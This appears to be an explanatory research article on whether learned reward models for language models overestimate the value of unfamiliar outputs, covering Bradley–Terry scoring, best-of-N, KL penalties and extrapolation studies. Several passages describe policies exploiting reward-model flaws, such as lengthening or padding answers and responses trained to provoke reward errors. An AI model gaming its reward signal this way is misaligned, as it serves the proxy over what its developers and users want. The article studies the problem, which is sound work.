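# Do learned reward models overestimate the value of unfamiliar outcomes?

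## Reward models and the claim that they err on the high side

A reward model is a trained model that scores an output or outcome as a proxy for human judgment or correctness. Developers of large language models use these scores to train their models and to choose among several answers to the same question. A training run can require tens of thousands of scores or many more, which is too many for people to provide in time.

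Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and fine-tune it on good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Comparisons have an advantage over further examples because qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer to copy, and because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

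Researchers often say that reward models tend to score unfamiliar outcomes too high. This claim can mean different things depending on where the scores come from.

### From comparisons to scores

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The question was who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and links scores to choices by the formula

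p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%.

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2.0 and the Zuma answer at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers Ramaphosa is about 82%. Training minimizes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the person chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if they chose Zuma. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer (0.18 if the person chose Ramaphosa, 0.82 if they chose Zuma).

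Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix where zero lies. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's account of how it trained an open language model, reports the scores that one reward model gave to answers in several public sets of human comparisons. In Arena Human Preference, the preferred answers averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In HH-RLHF, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The rejected answers in the first set outscore the preferred answers in the second by 16 points, but this doesn't show that they are better, because the scores have no common zero across datasets.

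Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a small component that outputs one number. The model will score any text, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the text resembles the comparisons used to train the model.

### The kinds in use

Scalar reward models, which output a single number, remain the default. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe theirs as classifiers trained on millions of human preference judgments. Amazon's team used Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made open model with 8 billion parameters, in the last of eight training stages. They put that stage last because a language model can exploit flaws in a learned reward more easily than flaws in a unit test, and a late stage gives it less time to do so. They also excluded prompts with complicated instructions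 from the stage because they found that the reward model could not score them reliably.

A scalar model normally scores a finished answer. In mathematics, a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so process reward models score each step of the reasoning. Their training labels may come from people who mark steps as right or wrong, which is expensive. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step and the step's value is the fraction of attempts that end correctly. Six successes out of eight would give a value of 0.75. This value estimates the chance of success from that step on, which is not quite the same as whether the step is valid.

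A process score can also serve as partial credit. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) have a model output a probability for each possible location of the first error in a solution. If the first error in a four-step solution is certain to be at step three, half the solution is sound, and their formula gives it 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the final answer is wrong.

The third kind is a language model that acts as a judge. It reads an answer, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and generates a verdict, often after a written assessment. The Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), tasks with checkable answers still use rules and test cases, while a rubric-guided "generative reward model" scores the rest. The same network writes and judges the answers, and reinforcement learning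 trains it to do both at once. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a separate judge, a large Qwen3 model trained for the purpose. Given a conversation and two candidate replies, the judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks the two. It does this for every pair of replies to a prompt.

According to Agnihotri and Kapoor's summary, Moonshot's Kimi K3 goes further by having its judge write its own rubric and rank the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. It is hard to say how widespread such methods are. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document them only in part. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and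 consistency over a long dialogue.

Sodhi and colleagues compared scalar reward models with judges by searching for the rubric under which a judge's choices best matched those of an OpenAI reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users, one of the best-matching rubrics ranked relevance first, concrete deliverables second and accuracy fourth. The reward model had learned this ordering from the comparisons, without anyone at OpenAI writing it down.

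### How the scores steer a model

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the language model in training the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most versions of RLHF do not maximize the score alone. They maximize

average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an answer and averages this over the answers that the policy writes. An answer that has become twenty times as probable contributes log 20, or about 3.0, and with τ = 0.1 that costs 0.3 points of reward. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the term: without it, the policy may drift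 far from its start and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

The restraint can be very light. Agnihotri and Kapoor set τ to 0.001, so the same twentyfold change would lower the reward by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each of 100 training steps, their policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, and the algorithm favored answers that scored above the average for that problem. The reward model scored 25,600 answers in all, from a policy that kept changing during training.

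Best-of-N needs no further training. A developer draws N answers from the same language model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 100, the reward model would rank the kept answer in roughly the top one percent of the language model's answers.

Both methods apply the reward model to text unlike the data it learned from. Some extrapolation is unavoidable because there are so many possible texts. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows some 10^51 different sequences of only ten tokens. Pan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because the policy moves further from the training data as it changes, and the reward model has to extrapolate where it could earlier interpolate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked this drift in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via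 Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They counted an answer as unsupported if it contained a token that had no probability of appearing at that point under the reward model's training data, and the share of unsupported answers rose during training. The KL term is not designed to prevent this, since it measures distance from the starting policy, and a policy can stay fairly close to its start while writing things that the reward model's data never covered.

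Best-of-N doesn't change the language model, so each candidate taken alone is an ordinary sample, but selecting the highest scorer makes the kept answer unusual. The larger N is, the rarer the kind of answer that gets selected. People who compare a few ordinary answers per question will rarely have judged anything like the top scorer out of a hundred or a thousand.

### What the claim says

Researchers who study these failures distinguish the proxy reward, the score from the reward model being optimized, from the gold reward, which represents what the developers want. Ideally the gold reward would be human judgment, but that is expensive to collect, so most experiments use a gold model, a stronger reward model that stands in for the true value. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) follows this pattern with current judges. It trains policies against small generative reward models,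 then rates the policies on a separate "Gold" scale, in Elo points like those used to rate chess players.

Dai and colleagues write that a reward model, unable to assess unseen responses accurately, "may overestimate the reward signal". *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) makes the weaker claim that reward models may give high rewards to certain low-quality samples from outside the training distribution. A reward model that overrates some unfamiliar answers and underrates others by the same total amount would fit the weaker claim, even though its average error would be zero.

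A reward model's signed error is its predicted value minus the true value, both measured relative to the same reference, so a positive error is an overestimate. The full claim is that this error tends to be positive for unfamiliar outcomes and grows as they become less familiar, and that developers should therefore discount the scores of such outcomes. "Unfamiliar" may mean unlike the training data or unlike the world as people know it. A parallel argument for caution in value learning, the attempt to have machines infer what people want, relies on the second meaning.

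This bundles together three questions:

1. Is the average error upward across unfamiliar inputs, before anyone selects among them?
2. Is the error upward among the outputs that training or best-of-N selects?
3. Are the human judgments themselves biased when the outcome is unfamiliar?

A reward model can be accurate on average and still overestimate the options people choose by using it. Suppose a restaurant app has learned from Maria's ratings of Italian restaurants, and she moves to a neighborhood with ten Korean ones. She would give each of them 6 out of 10 on a first visit. The app has little relevant data and predicts 7 for five of them and 5 for the other five, so its average error is zero. But Maria goes to the restaurants with the highest predictions, and she rates each of those one point lower than the app predicted. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

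Now suppose that Maria marks down food she is not used to, and that after a few months she would give all ten restaurants an 8. The app predicts her first-visit ratings without any average bias, but those ratings are themselves two points too low. Measured against her settled opinion, even the restaurant she picked was underestimated by a point. (If novelty charmed her instead, the bias would run the other way.)

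A discount would change the app's recommendation here. The app predicts that Maria would rate a Korean restaurant 7, so it recommends that over a nearby Italian place she knows well and reliably rates 6.5. If it took one point off every prediction for an unfamiliar restaurant, it would recommend the Italian place instead. That would give her a better dinner if her first-visit ratings are the true value, but a worse one if her settled opinion is.

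## Deciding what counts as an overestimate and what counts as unfamiliar

Maria rated restaurants out of 10, so it made sense to say that the app's prediction was a point too high. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such scale, so anyone testing whether it overestimates unfamiliar outcomes must first decide what "high" is relative to. They must also decide what makes an outcome unfamiliar. Researchers have made both choices in several ways, some of which cannot reveal an overestimate.

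### Why a raw score cannot be too high

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change how well a reward model fits the comparisons. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can be different for every prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer about a recipe and subtract 40 from the score of every answer about a tax return, and it would fit the comparisons equally well. A score of 7 therefore can't be called too high or too low on its own. It also isn't the probability that the answer is correct, since turning scores into probabilities takes a separate calibration step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

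Comparing answers across prompts would remove most of this freedom. If people judged the recipe answer against the tax answer, their choices would determine the difference between the two constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt, and argues that comparing across prompts can improve the labels because the gaps in quality tend to be larger.

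In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, with the same correct answer for both versions. On average, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems, 0.08 lower on logic problems and 0.14 lower on planning problems. Yang concludes that the models have unstable dialect preferences. But the two versions are different prompts, and a model trained on comparisons within a prompt can add a different constant to each prompt's scores without fitting those comparisons any worse. The gap may not matter in training either, since an algorithm that measures each answer against the average for its own prompt cancels it out.

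Ratios are a worse way to measure overestimation, because reward scores have no true zero. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) divided the average proxy reward by the size of its starting value, did the same for accuracy on math problems, and subtracted the second result from the first. A proxy reward that rises from 0.5 to 1.5 has tripled, but if every score were 10 points higher, the same rise would be less than 10%. Accuracy does have a true zero, but a starting accuracy of zero causes a different problem. For one of the study's three policies, the gap reached −3 million. A starting batch with no correct answers would explain this, because the formula would then divide by about 0.00000012, a constant included only to avoid division by zero, and turn a later accuracy of 36% into 3 million. They take the mostly negative gaps as evidence of overestimation, but they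 define the gap as proxy minus true, so a negative gap suggests underestimation.

### Measuring the error against a familiar response

The remedy is to measure the predicted value and the true value from the same starting point. Take a familiar response to the same prompt, such as one that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and call it the reference. For a new response y,

signed error = [r(y) − r(reference)] − [v(y) − v(reference)],

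where r is the reward model's score and v is the true value in the same units. Any constant for that prompt now cancels.

If a new response scores 1.5 above the reference, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer it 82% of the time. If people actually prefer it 60% of the time, the error, predicted minus observed, is +22 percentage points. In score units, a 60% win rate corresponds to a difference of log(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.4, so the error is 1.5 − 0.4, or about +1.1. The reward model ranked the two responses correctly, since most people preferred the new one, but it overestimated how much better the new one was.

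When win rates are near 0% or 100%, a large error in score units can be a small error in win rate. If the predicted difference is 4.1 and the true one is 3.0, the error is still +1.1 in score units, but the win rates are 98.4% and 95.3%, only 3 points apart. A study that reports win rates could therefore find a shrinking error as a policy's scores climb, even if the error in score units is constant or growing. But differences in score units are hard to estimate at these extremes, because one extra win can change the estimate a lot. With 100 comparisons, a change from 98 wins to 99 moves the estimated difference from 3.9 to 4.6, and 100 wins make it infinite. Both units work in the middle of the range, though 100 comparisons still leave a standard error of about 5 points on the win rate.

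An error in the reference's score also distorts the comparison. If the reward model underrates the reference by 0.5, every new response to that prompt will look overrated by an extra 0.5. Using many reference responses reduces the dependence on any one of them. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) rates a response by the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting half. An average response then lands near 0.5 whatever the reward model's constant is. Researchers could compute the same share with a gold model and subtract it from the reward model's share. If the reward model puts a response above 95% of the reference responses and the gold model puts it above 70%, the error is +25 percentage points.

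However, this scale has a maximum of 1, which a response gets if it outscores every reference response, no matter by how much. The error at that maximum can't be negative, because the gold model's share can only be equal or lower. A study that looked only at top-scoring responses would therefore find an upward error in almost any imperfect reward model, whether or not the responses were unfamiliar.

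Win rates also don't measure how strongly people prefer one option over another. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on a circumstance the learner cannot observe, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their average chance of winning rather than their average benefit. For example, an answer about a painkiller might leave out a warning. For 60% of readers, the shorter answer is slightly better, worth +1. The other 40% take a second drug that interacts with the painkiller, and for them the omission is worth −10. If each reader prefers what is better for them, the short answer wins 60% of the time, and a reward model that predicts 60% has no error by this measure, even though the average benefit is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

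One advantage of a win rate is that researchers can define it without a theory of where preferences come from. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that the win rate of best-of-N answers against a reference is well defined even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But researchers can estimate it from existing comparisons only where those comparisons cover the relevant answers, and they will often need to collect new comparisons for the rare answers that best-of-N selects.

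### Success rates and gold models

Tasks with checkable answers have a natural scale, which is the probability that a solution is correct. If a reward model gives each of 100 solutions a 75% chance of being correct and 60 of them are, it overestimates by 15 percentage points on average. This measurement doesn't need a reference response. It suits process reward models, whose scores are often meant as probabilities of success.

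An average error can still mislead. Suppose a reward model gives every solution a 50% chance of being correct, when 80% of solutions to easy problems and 20% of solutions to hard ones are correct. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero. If the unfamiliar problems in a test are the hard ones, unfamiliarity will seem to cause a 30-point overestimate that is due entirely to difficulty. For partial solutions, the true value also depends on which model finishes them. From a given step, a strong model might succeed six times out of eight and a weak one twice, so a score of 0.75 would be exactly right for the first and 50 points too high for the second. These success rates also count solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

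When no one can check the answer and a gold model supplies the true value, the gold model's scores have their own arbitrary scale. To make proxy and gold scores comparable, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for ordinary samples from the starting model. In the strictest version of their test, an attack on a reward model counted as successful only if the response's proxy score was above average and its gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The signed error, which is the standardized proxy score minus the standardized gold score, is then more than +1.96.

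Standardizing the scores makes the average error on ordinary samples zero. That is acceptable for testing the claim, which compares unfamiliar responses with ordinary ones, but it would hide a reward model that overrates everything. Standardizing also exaggerates small differences in quality when a model's answers to a prompt are nearly identical, because those differences then amount to many standard deviations. Even among ordinary samples, selecting responses with high proxy scores produces overestimates if the proxy and gold scores are imperfectly correlated. For example, if the correlation is 0.7, responses with a proxy score of +2 will have an average gold score of about +1.4, an overestimate of 0.6.

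Finally, a gold model is itself a reward model and has to extrapolate. The one in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* learned from Reddit votes on stories by human writers, and agreed with the votes on 79% of story pairs held out from its training. It then rated stories that language models wrote during their own training, for which there were no votes. The smaller proxy models learned from the gold model's labels and came from the same Qwen3 family, so they may well share some of its mistakes. If a proxy and the gold model overrate a story by the same amount, the measured error is zero. Experiments of this kind also fit Elo ratings separately for each evaluator, so a rating of 800 from both models would not mean that they agree.

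### Measuring distance from the training data

The simplest way to measure unfamiliarity is to train a classifier to tell new examples from training examples. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model for this, on image collections and product reviews. It defines distance as the average probability the classifier gives that a test example came from the test set. This is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier always separates them. The score describes a whole dataset rather than a single response, and it can't rise above 1 even if the data becomes more unfamiliar. The classifier may also pick up on something irrelevant to quality, such as a greeting that opens every new response.

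Disagreement among reward models can be used to measure how unfamiliar a response is. Bukharin and colleagues train several reward models on different parts of the data or from different random seeds, and take the standard deviation of their scores for each response. The idea is that the data determine the scores of familiar responses, while the scores of unfamiliar ones vary by chance. But two reward models can agree on every comparison and still differ by an arbitrary constant in their scores for all the answers to one prompt, and the standard deviation counts this as disagreement. Standardizing each model's scores over a whole dataset removes one constant per model but leaves the constants that vary between prompts. Subtracting each model's score for a reference response to the same prompt would remove those as well.

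Agreement between reward models doesn't prove that a response is familiar, because models with similar data and architecture can all overestimate the same strange response, as Dai and colleagues warn. Disagreement, in turn, is a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between disagreement and gold score on samples from the starting model, compared with −0.70 on responses from a policy they had trained to provoke disagreement. Some of the second correlation probably comes from how they measured disagreement. Their formula at this stage subtracts a multiple of one reward model's score from the other's, so disagreement rises when the subtracted score is low, and a low score is itself a sign of poor quality.

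KL divergence from the starting policy is the easiest distance to compute, since RLHF usually tracks it already. For best-of-N, if no two answers tie, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100. This value is the same whatever data the reward model was trained on, so it doesn't measure how unfamiliar the answers are to that model. Dai and colleagues compared training runs with KL penalties of different strengths against their own method, which steers the policy toward tokens found in the reward data. With KL penalties, the gold reward started to fall at fairly short distances from the starting policy, while with their method it kept rising at longer ones. A policy can evidently move far from its start and still produce answers that the reward model scores reliably.

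Token-level support is the measure most closely tied to the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues keep the part of the reward model that predicts the next token and train it on the same preference data as the scores. It then estimates how probable each token of a new response would be in that data. In their main experiments, a token is unsupported if this probability is below 0.0001. One unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported, so longer responses are more likely to fail. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses would fail and about 39% of 500-token ones. Responses tend to lengthen during training, and in these experiments ordinary reinforcement learning pushed them close to the maximum length, so some of what the measure records as unfamiliarity may be length.

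Measures of unfamiliarity can disagree. Sahoo and colleagues used a reward model's internal representations to measure how far three policies' responses lay from the center of its training data. They also measured how much three reward models disagreed about the responses. The two measures ranked the policies in opposite orders. With only three policies, that would happen by chance one time in six, but a plausible explanation is that the center of a varied dataset is an average, and a response can lie near the average without resembling any example in the data.

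Measures of unfamiliarity also disagree about dialect. Yang used a model that represents the meaning of sentences as vectors and found similarities above 0.98 between standard English and rule-based versions in five other dialects. By that measure, the dialect texts are hardly unfamiliar. But nine pretrained language models predicted African American Vernacular English much less accurately than standard English with the same content. The average gap in their losses means that a typical token was only about 57% as probable, so a measure based on token probabilities would rate this kind of text as much more unfamiliar.

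Which type of reward model is more accurate "out of distribution" may also depend on how the new data differs from the training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary scalar reward models with implicit ones, which score a response by how much more probable it is under a trained language model than under the original. Both types were trained on the same general-purpose preference data. The scalar models were usually more accurate when responses were paraphrased or translated into another language, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

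### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

Dai and colleagues used token-level support to test whether reward models do worse on unfamiliar responses. They paired each response that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning with one from the initial model to the same prompt. They then used a gold model to judge which was better and measured how often the proxy reward model's ranking matched. In the run they highlight, the rankings matched on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was about half as large in a second run with a different random seed (71.56% against 62.25%) and nearly as large in a third (74.81% against 59.01%).

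This is good evidence that the reward model becomes less reliable, but not that it overestimates. Accuracy, as Razin and colleagues define it, measures only whether the better response gets the higher score. Suppose the gold model rates half of 100 unsupported responses above the initial model's response and half below, and the proxy ranks 58 of the 100 pairs correctly. In the 42 pairs it gets wrong, it might have rated the unsupported response too high every time, too low every time, or too high in 21 and too low in 21. Its accuracy is 58% in all three cases. The proxy can also rank a pair correctly but misjudge how strong the preference is, as in the example of the response that people preferred 60% of the time instead of the predicted 82%.

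Dai and colleagues report only the total. Even a breakdown by direction would not show whether the average error is upward before anyone selects among responses, because their responses came from a policy that was already learning to score well with the proxy. Accuracy might also have dropped partly because the unsupported responses were closer in quality to the initial ones, which would make them harder to rank correctly even if the errors in the scores were no larger.

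In at least one case, reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar text but seem to have underestimated its value. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on a standard benchmark, both in its original form and translated by a program into African American Language, the paper's term for the variety that Yang studied. The models were 4 points less accurate on the translated version on average. The researchers then gave each model a prompt in African American Language with two versions of the same reply, one in that variety and one in mainstream English. The scores for the two versions can be compared because the prompt was the same. All 17 models gave the mainstream version the higher average score. If the two versions are equally good, the models underestimated the less familiar one.

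People who checked the program's translations of social media posts rated the naturalness of its phonetic spellings at only about 3 out of 5, so the lower scores may partly reflect awkward text. On pairs by human writers, mostly tweets and their rewrites with no prompt, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two showed no clear difference. The human-written pairs therefore don't support the consistent penalty for unfamiliar language that the benchmark result alone would suggest.

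### Distance from the world as it is

All of these measures compare one text with other texts. The argument for caution in value learning is about status quo distance, which is how far an outcome is from the world people know today. An outcome can be close by one kind of distance and far by the other.

A reward model's training data might contain thousands of comparisons between essays on whether to abolish private cars, so a new essay on the subject would be familiar by any of the measures above. But the people who judged those essays have probably never lived in a country without private cars. They might like living in one much more than they expect, or much less. The reward model could predict their judgments perfectly and still be wrong about how good the outcome would be, and more comparisons on the topic would not help.

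The reverse case is a familiar outcome described in unfamiliar words, such as a family dinner described in a rare dialect. Anyone who can read the description would recognize the scene, but the words may be almost absent from the training data. If the reward model gives the description a low score, it is not penalizing an unfamiliar outcome.

An outcome can be unfamiliar both in itself and in how it is described, like a city without names or property described in an invented notation. If a reward model scores this city too high, one example can't show whether the notation or the city caused the error. Researchers could describe the city in both the notation and plain English, then do the same for an ordinary town. Comparing the errors on the two descriptions of each place would isolate the effect of the wording. Comparing the errors on the two places in plain English would come closer to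 isolating the effect of the outcome, as long as the training data covered the wording of both descriptions equally well.

Reward models also make errors on familiar outcomes. Dai and colleagues note that human raters tend to like detail, and that language models learn to exploit this by writing longer answers. A reward model may overrate a padded answer to an everyday cooking question, even though both the text and the subject are commonplace. The claim is that overestimation grows as outcomes become less familiar, so a test of it needs familiar cases like this one for comparison.

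An outcome's distance from the status quo also depends on whose status quo is used. Hospital care that is free to the patient is normal in Britain but would be a major change in the United States, so British and American raters would place the same description at very different distances from the status quo, even though its distance from the training data is the same. The date matters too, because a law that took effect last month is part of the status quo, but a reward model trained last year has no data about life under it.

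## Predicting how a reward model extrapolates

Reward models are neural networks, and research on how neural networks behave on unfamiliar inputs supports three different expectations. As responses become less familiar, the scores might drift toward a constant, continue in a straight line from the edge of the training data, or follow a shortcut such as length. Each of these can produce either overestimates or underestimates.

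### Reversion to a constant guess

In 2023 Kang and colleagues found that the predictions of ordinary networks moved toward a constant guess as inputs became less familiar. This guess is the single output that would have the lowest average loss if the network gave it for every training example. With squared error it is the average training label, and for a classifier it is each class's share of the training examples. The pattern held on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The conventional view had been that networks make erratic, overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

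The proposed explanation starts with what a layer of a network does. It multiplies the features it receives (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights, then adds constants known as bias terms, which have nothing to do with bias in the sense of a lopsided error. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Training leaves the weights responsive mainly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs lie.
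2. The features of an unfamiliar input line up less well with those directions, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers.
3. The shrinkage compounds from layer to layer, until the late layers carry little information about the input.
4. The bias terms then determine most of the output, and together they produce something close to the best constant guess.

Suppose the bias terms contribute 1 to a score, and the features add 3 for a good response and subtract 3 for a bad one. The scores are 4 and −2. If the features shrink to a tenth of their size, the scores become 1.3 and 0.7.

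Kang and colleagues checked these steps in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. They also proved that, in a simplified type of network, the output collapses if the features at any layer fall outside a narrow set of directions. The fourth step has the weakest theoretical support, because the simplified network's final bias term depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It therefore matches the constant guess only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

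The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers altered images of digits to fool the classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant guess, and the internal features grew instead of shrinking. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions reverted to the constant guess when the researchers blurred the photographs, but rose higher and higher when they added speckled noise. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

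The result for Amazon reviews, the only one on text, is also weaker than it looks. To make the new reviews differ more from the training data, the researchers kept only those that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so these predictions would probably have been closer to the constant guess even if the reviews had been as familiar as the training data.

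### What reversion implies for the sign

If a reward model gives every unfamiliar outcome the same score c, its average signed error is c minus the average true value of those outcomes. Suppose c is the training average, and that average is 0. The error is then +2 if the unfamiliar outcomes are worth −2 on average, and −1 if they are worth +1. If the model's scores are instead halfway between the true values and the training average, the errors are half as large, +1 and −0.5.

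The error therefore grows as outcomes become less familiar, as the claim says, but the reward model overestimates an outcome only if its true value is below the constant. Random strings of words are worse than almost anything in the training data, so a reward model that reverts to the constant would overrate them. Answers from a newer, better language model than the one that supplied the training data may well be better than average, and the reward model would underrate those.

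Reversion can make a system cautious without making its estimates too low. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each response to a photograph from one of ten equally common classes. Naming the right class earned +1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. Any given class is right a tenth of the time, so the constant guess for naming it is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the photographs, the predictions approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstained more often.

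The value −3.5 is correct on average, because it underestimates the right class by 4.5 and overestimates each of the nine wrong ones by 0.5, and these errors cancel out. The value is this low because mistakes carry a heavy penalty and the training data covered every class equally. If the data had instead recorded the choices of a person who was right 90% of the time, the average reward for naming a class would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5. That is higher than the reward for abstaining, so a system that reverted to this average would guess even when the photograph was pure noise.

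The prediction is less definite for reward models trained on comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so a model that gives every response the same score fits the comparisons equally well whatever that score is. If a new response and the reference response are both unfamiliar, their scores should converge and the predicted win rate should approach 50%. This would overestimate a response that people prefer 30% of the time and underestimate one they prefer 70% of the time, by 20 points in each case. If only the new response is unfamiliar, its score drifts toward a value that the comparisons don't determine, which could be above or below the reference response's score.

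### Reversion in language-model reward models

In a follow-up, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on reward models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to judge whether answers to trivia and exam questions were correct (1) or incorrect (0). They called a question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. They used two versions of the training data. Half the answers to familiar questions were correct in both, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one and all incorrect in the other.

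As new questions became less familiar, the scores of both right and wrong answers moved toward 1 in the first version and toward 0 in the second. The scores therefore reverted to the average label of the *unfamiliar* training examples, which can be far from the average of the whole training set. If 40% of the answers to a new set of unfamiliar questions are correct, scores that fully revert will be too high by an average of 0.6 in the first version and too low by an average of 0.4 in the second.

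This suggests a way to predict the sign of the error from the training data. If a reward model learns from answers by a stronger language model, those answers will include accurate facts that the reward model cannot recognize. Those examples have high labels, so its default score for unfamiliar material will be high. If it learns from answers by the language model it was built from, the answers on obscure topics will contain many invented facts and have low labels, so the default will be low. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model of each type to score biographies and plot summaries, and only the one trained on the stronger model's answers overestimated unfamiliar answers.

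These reward models learned from labels for individual answers, so the experiments don't show what happens after training on comparisons. The questions were also unfamiliar only in content, not in style, and a reward model might react differently to questions written in a style it wasn't trained on.

### Continuing in a straight line

Older work on networks with ReLU units suggests the opposite. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. Beyond the last training example nothing makes the function bend, and the outermost piece continues forever. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the function becomes straight almost immediately outside the training range. A straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions along any direction from the origin.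 The slope depends on the direction and on the training data.

The sign of the error then depends on how the true value curves. A straight continuation overestimates a value that levels off or turns down, and underestimates one that accelerates. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) considers a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. Beyond 3 it predicts roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, an error of −9. If the target were −x², the same reasoning would give an error of +9.

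Linear extrapolation gives some support to the claim that reward models overestimate unfamiliar outcomes, because many good qualities in an answer have diminishing returns. Suppose the training answers contain up to three worked examples, and the third raises an answer's value from 5 to 6. A reward model that extends this trend in a straight line would score an answer with ten examples at 13, when readers might value it at 7.

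*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as an input is scaled up in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. If the classes are "good answer" and "bad answer", the network may become highly confident that the answer is bad. Overconfidence therefore doesn't imply a high score, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect one.

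It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, which rules out ordinary images. A sentence can't be scaled up either, because its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Language models also normalize their features in every block. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single such normalization step keeps the expected output bounded for any input. In the paper's tests on simple curves, networks without this step continued the local trend, while networks with it soon leveled off.

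But a score can level off far from the average. Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² with a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. No training label was above 9, yet the network's output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

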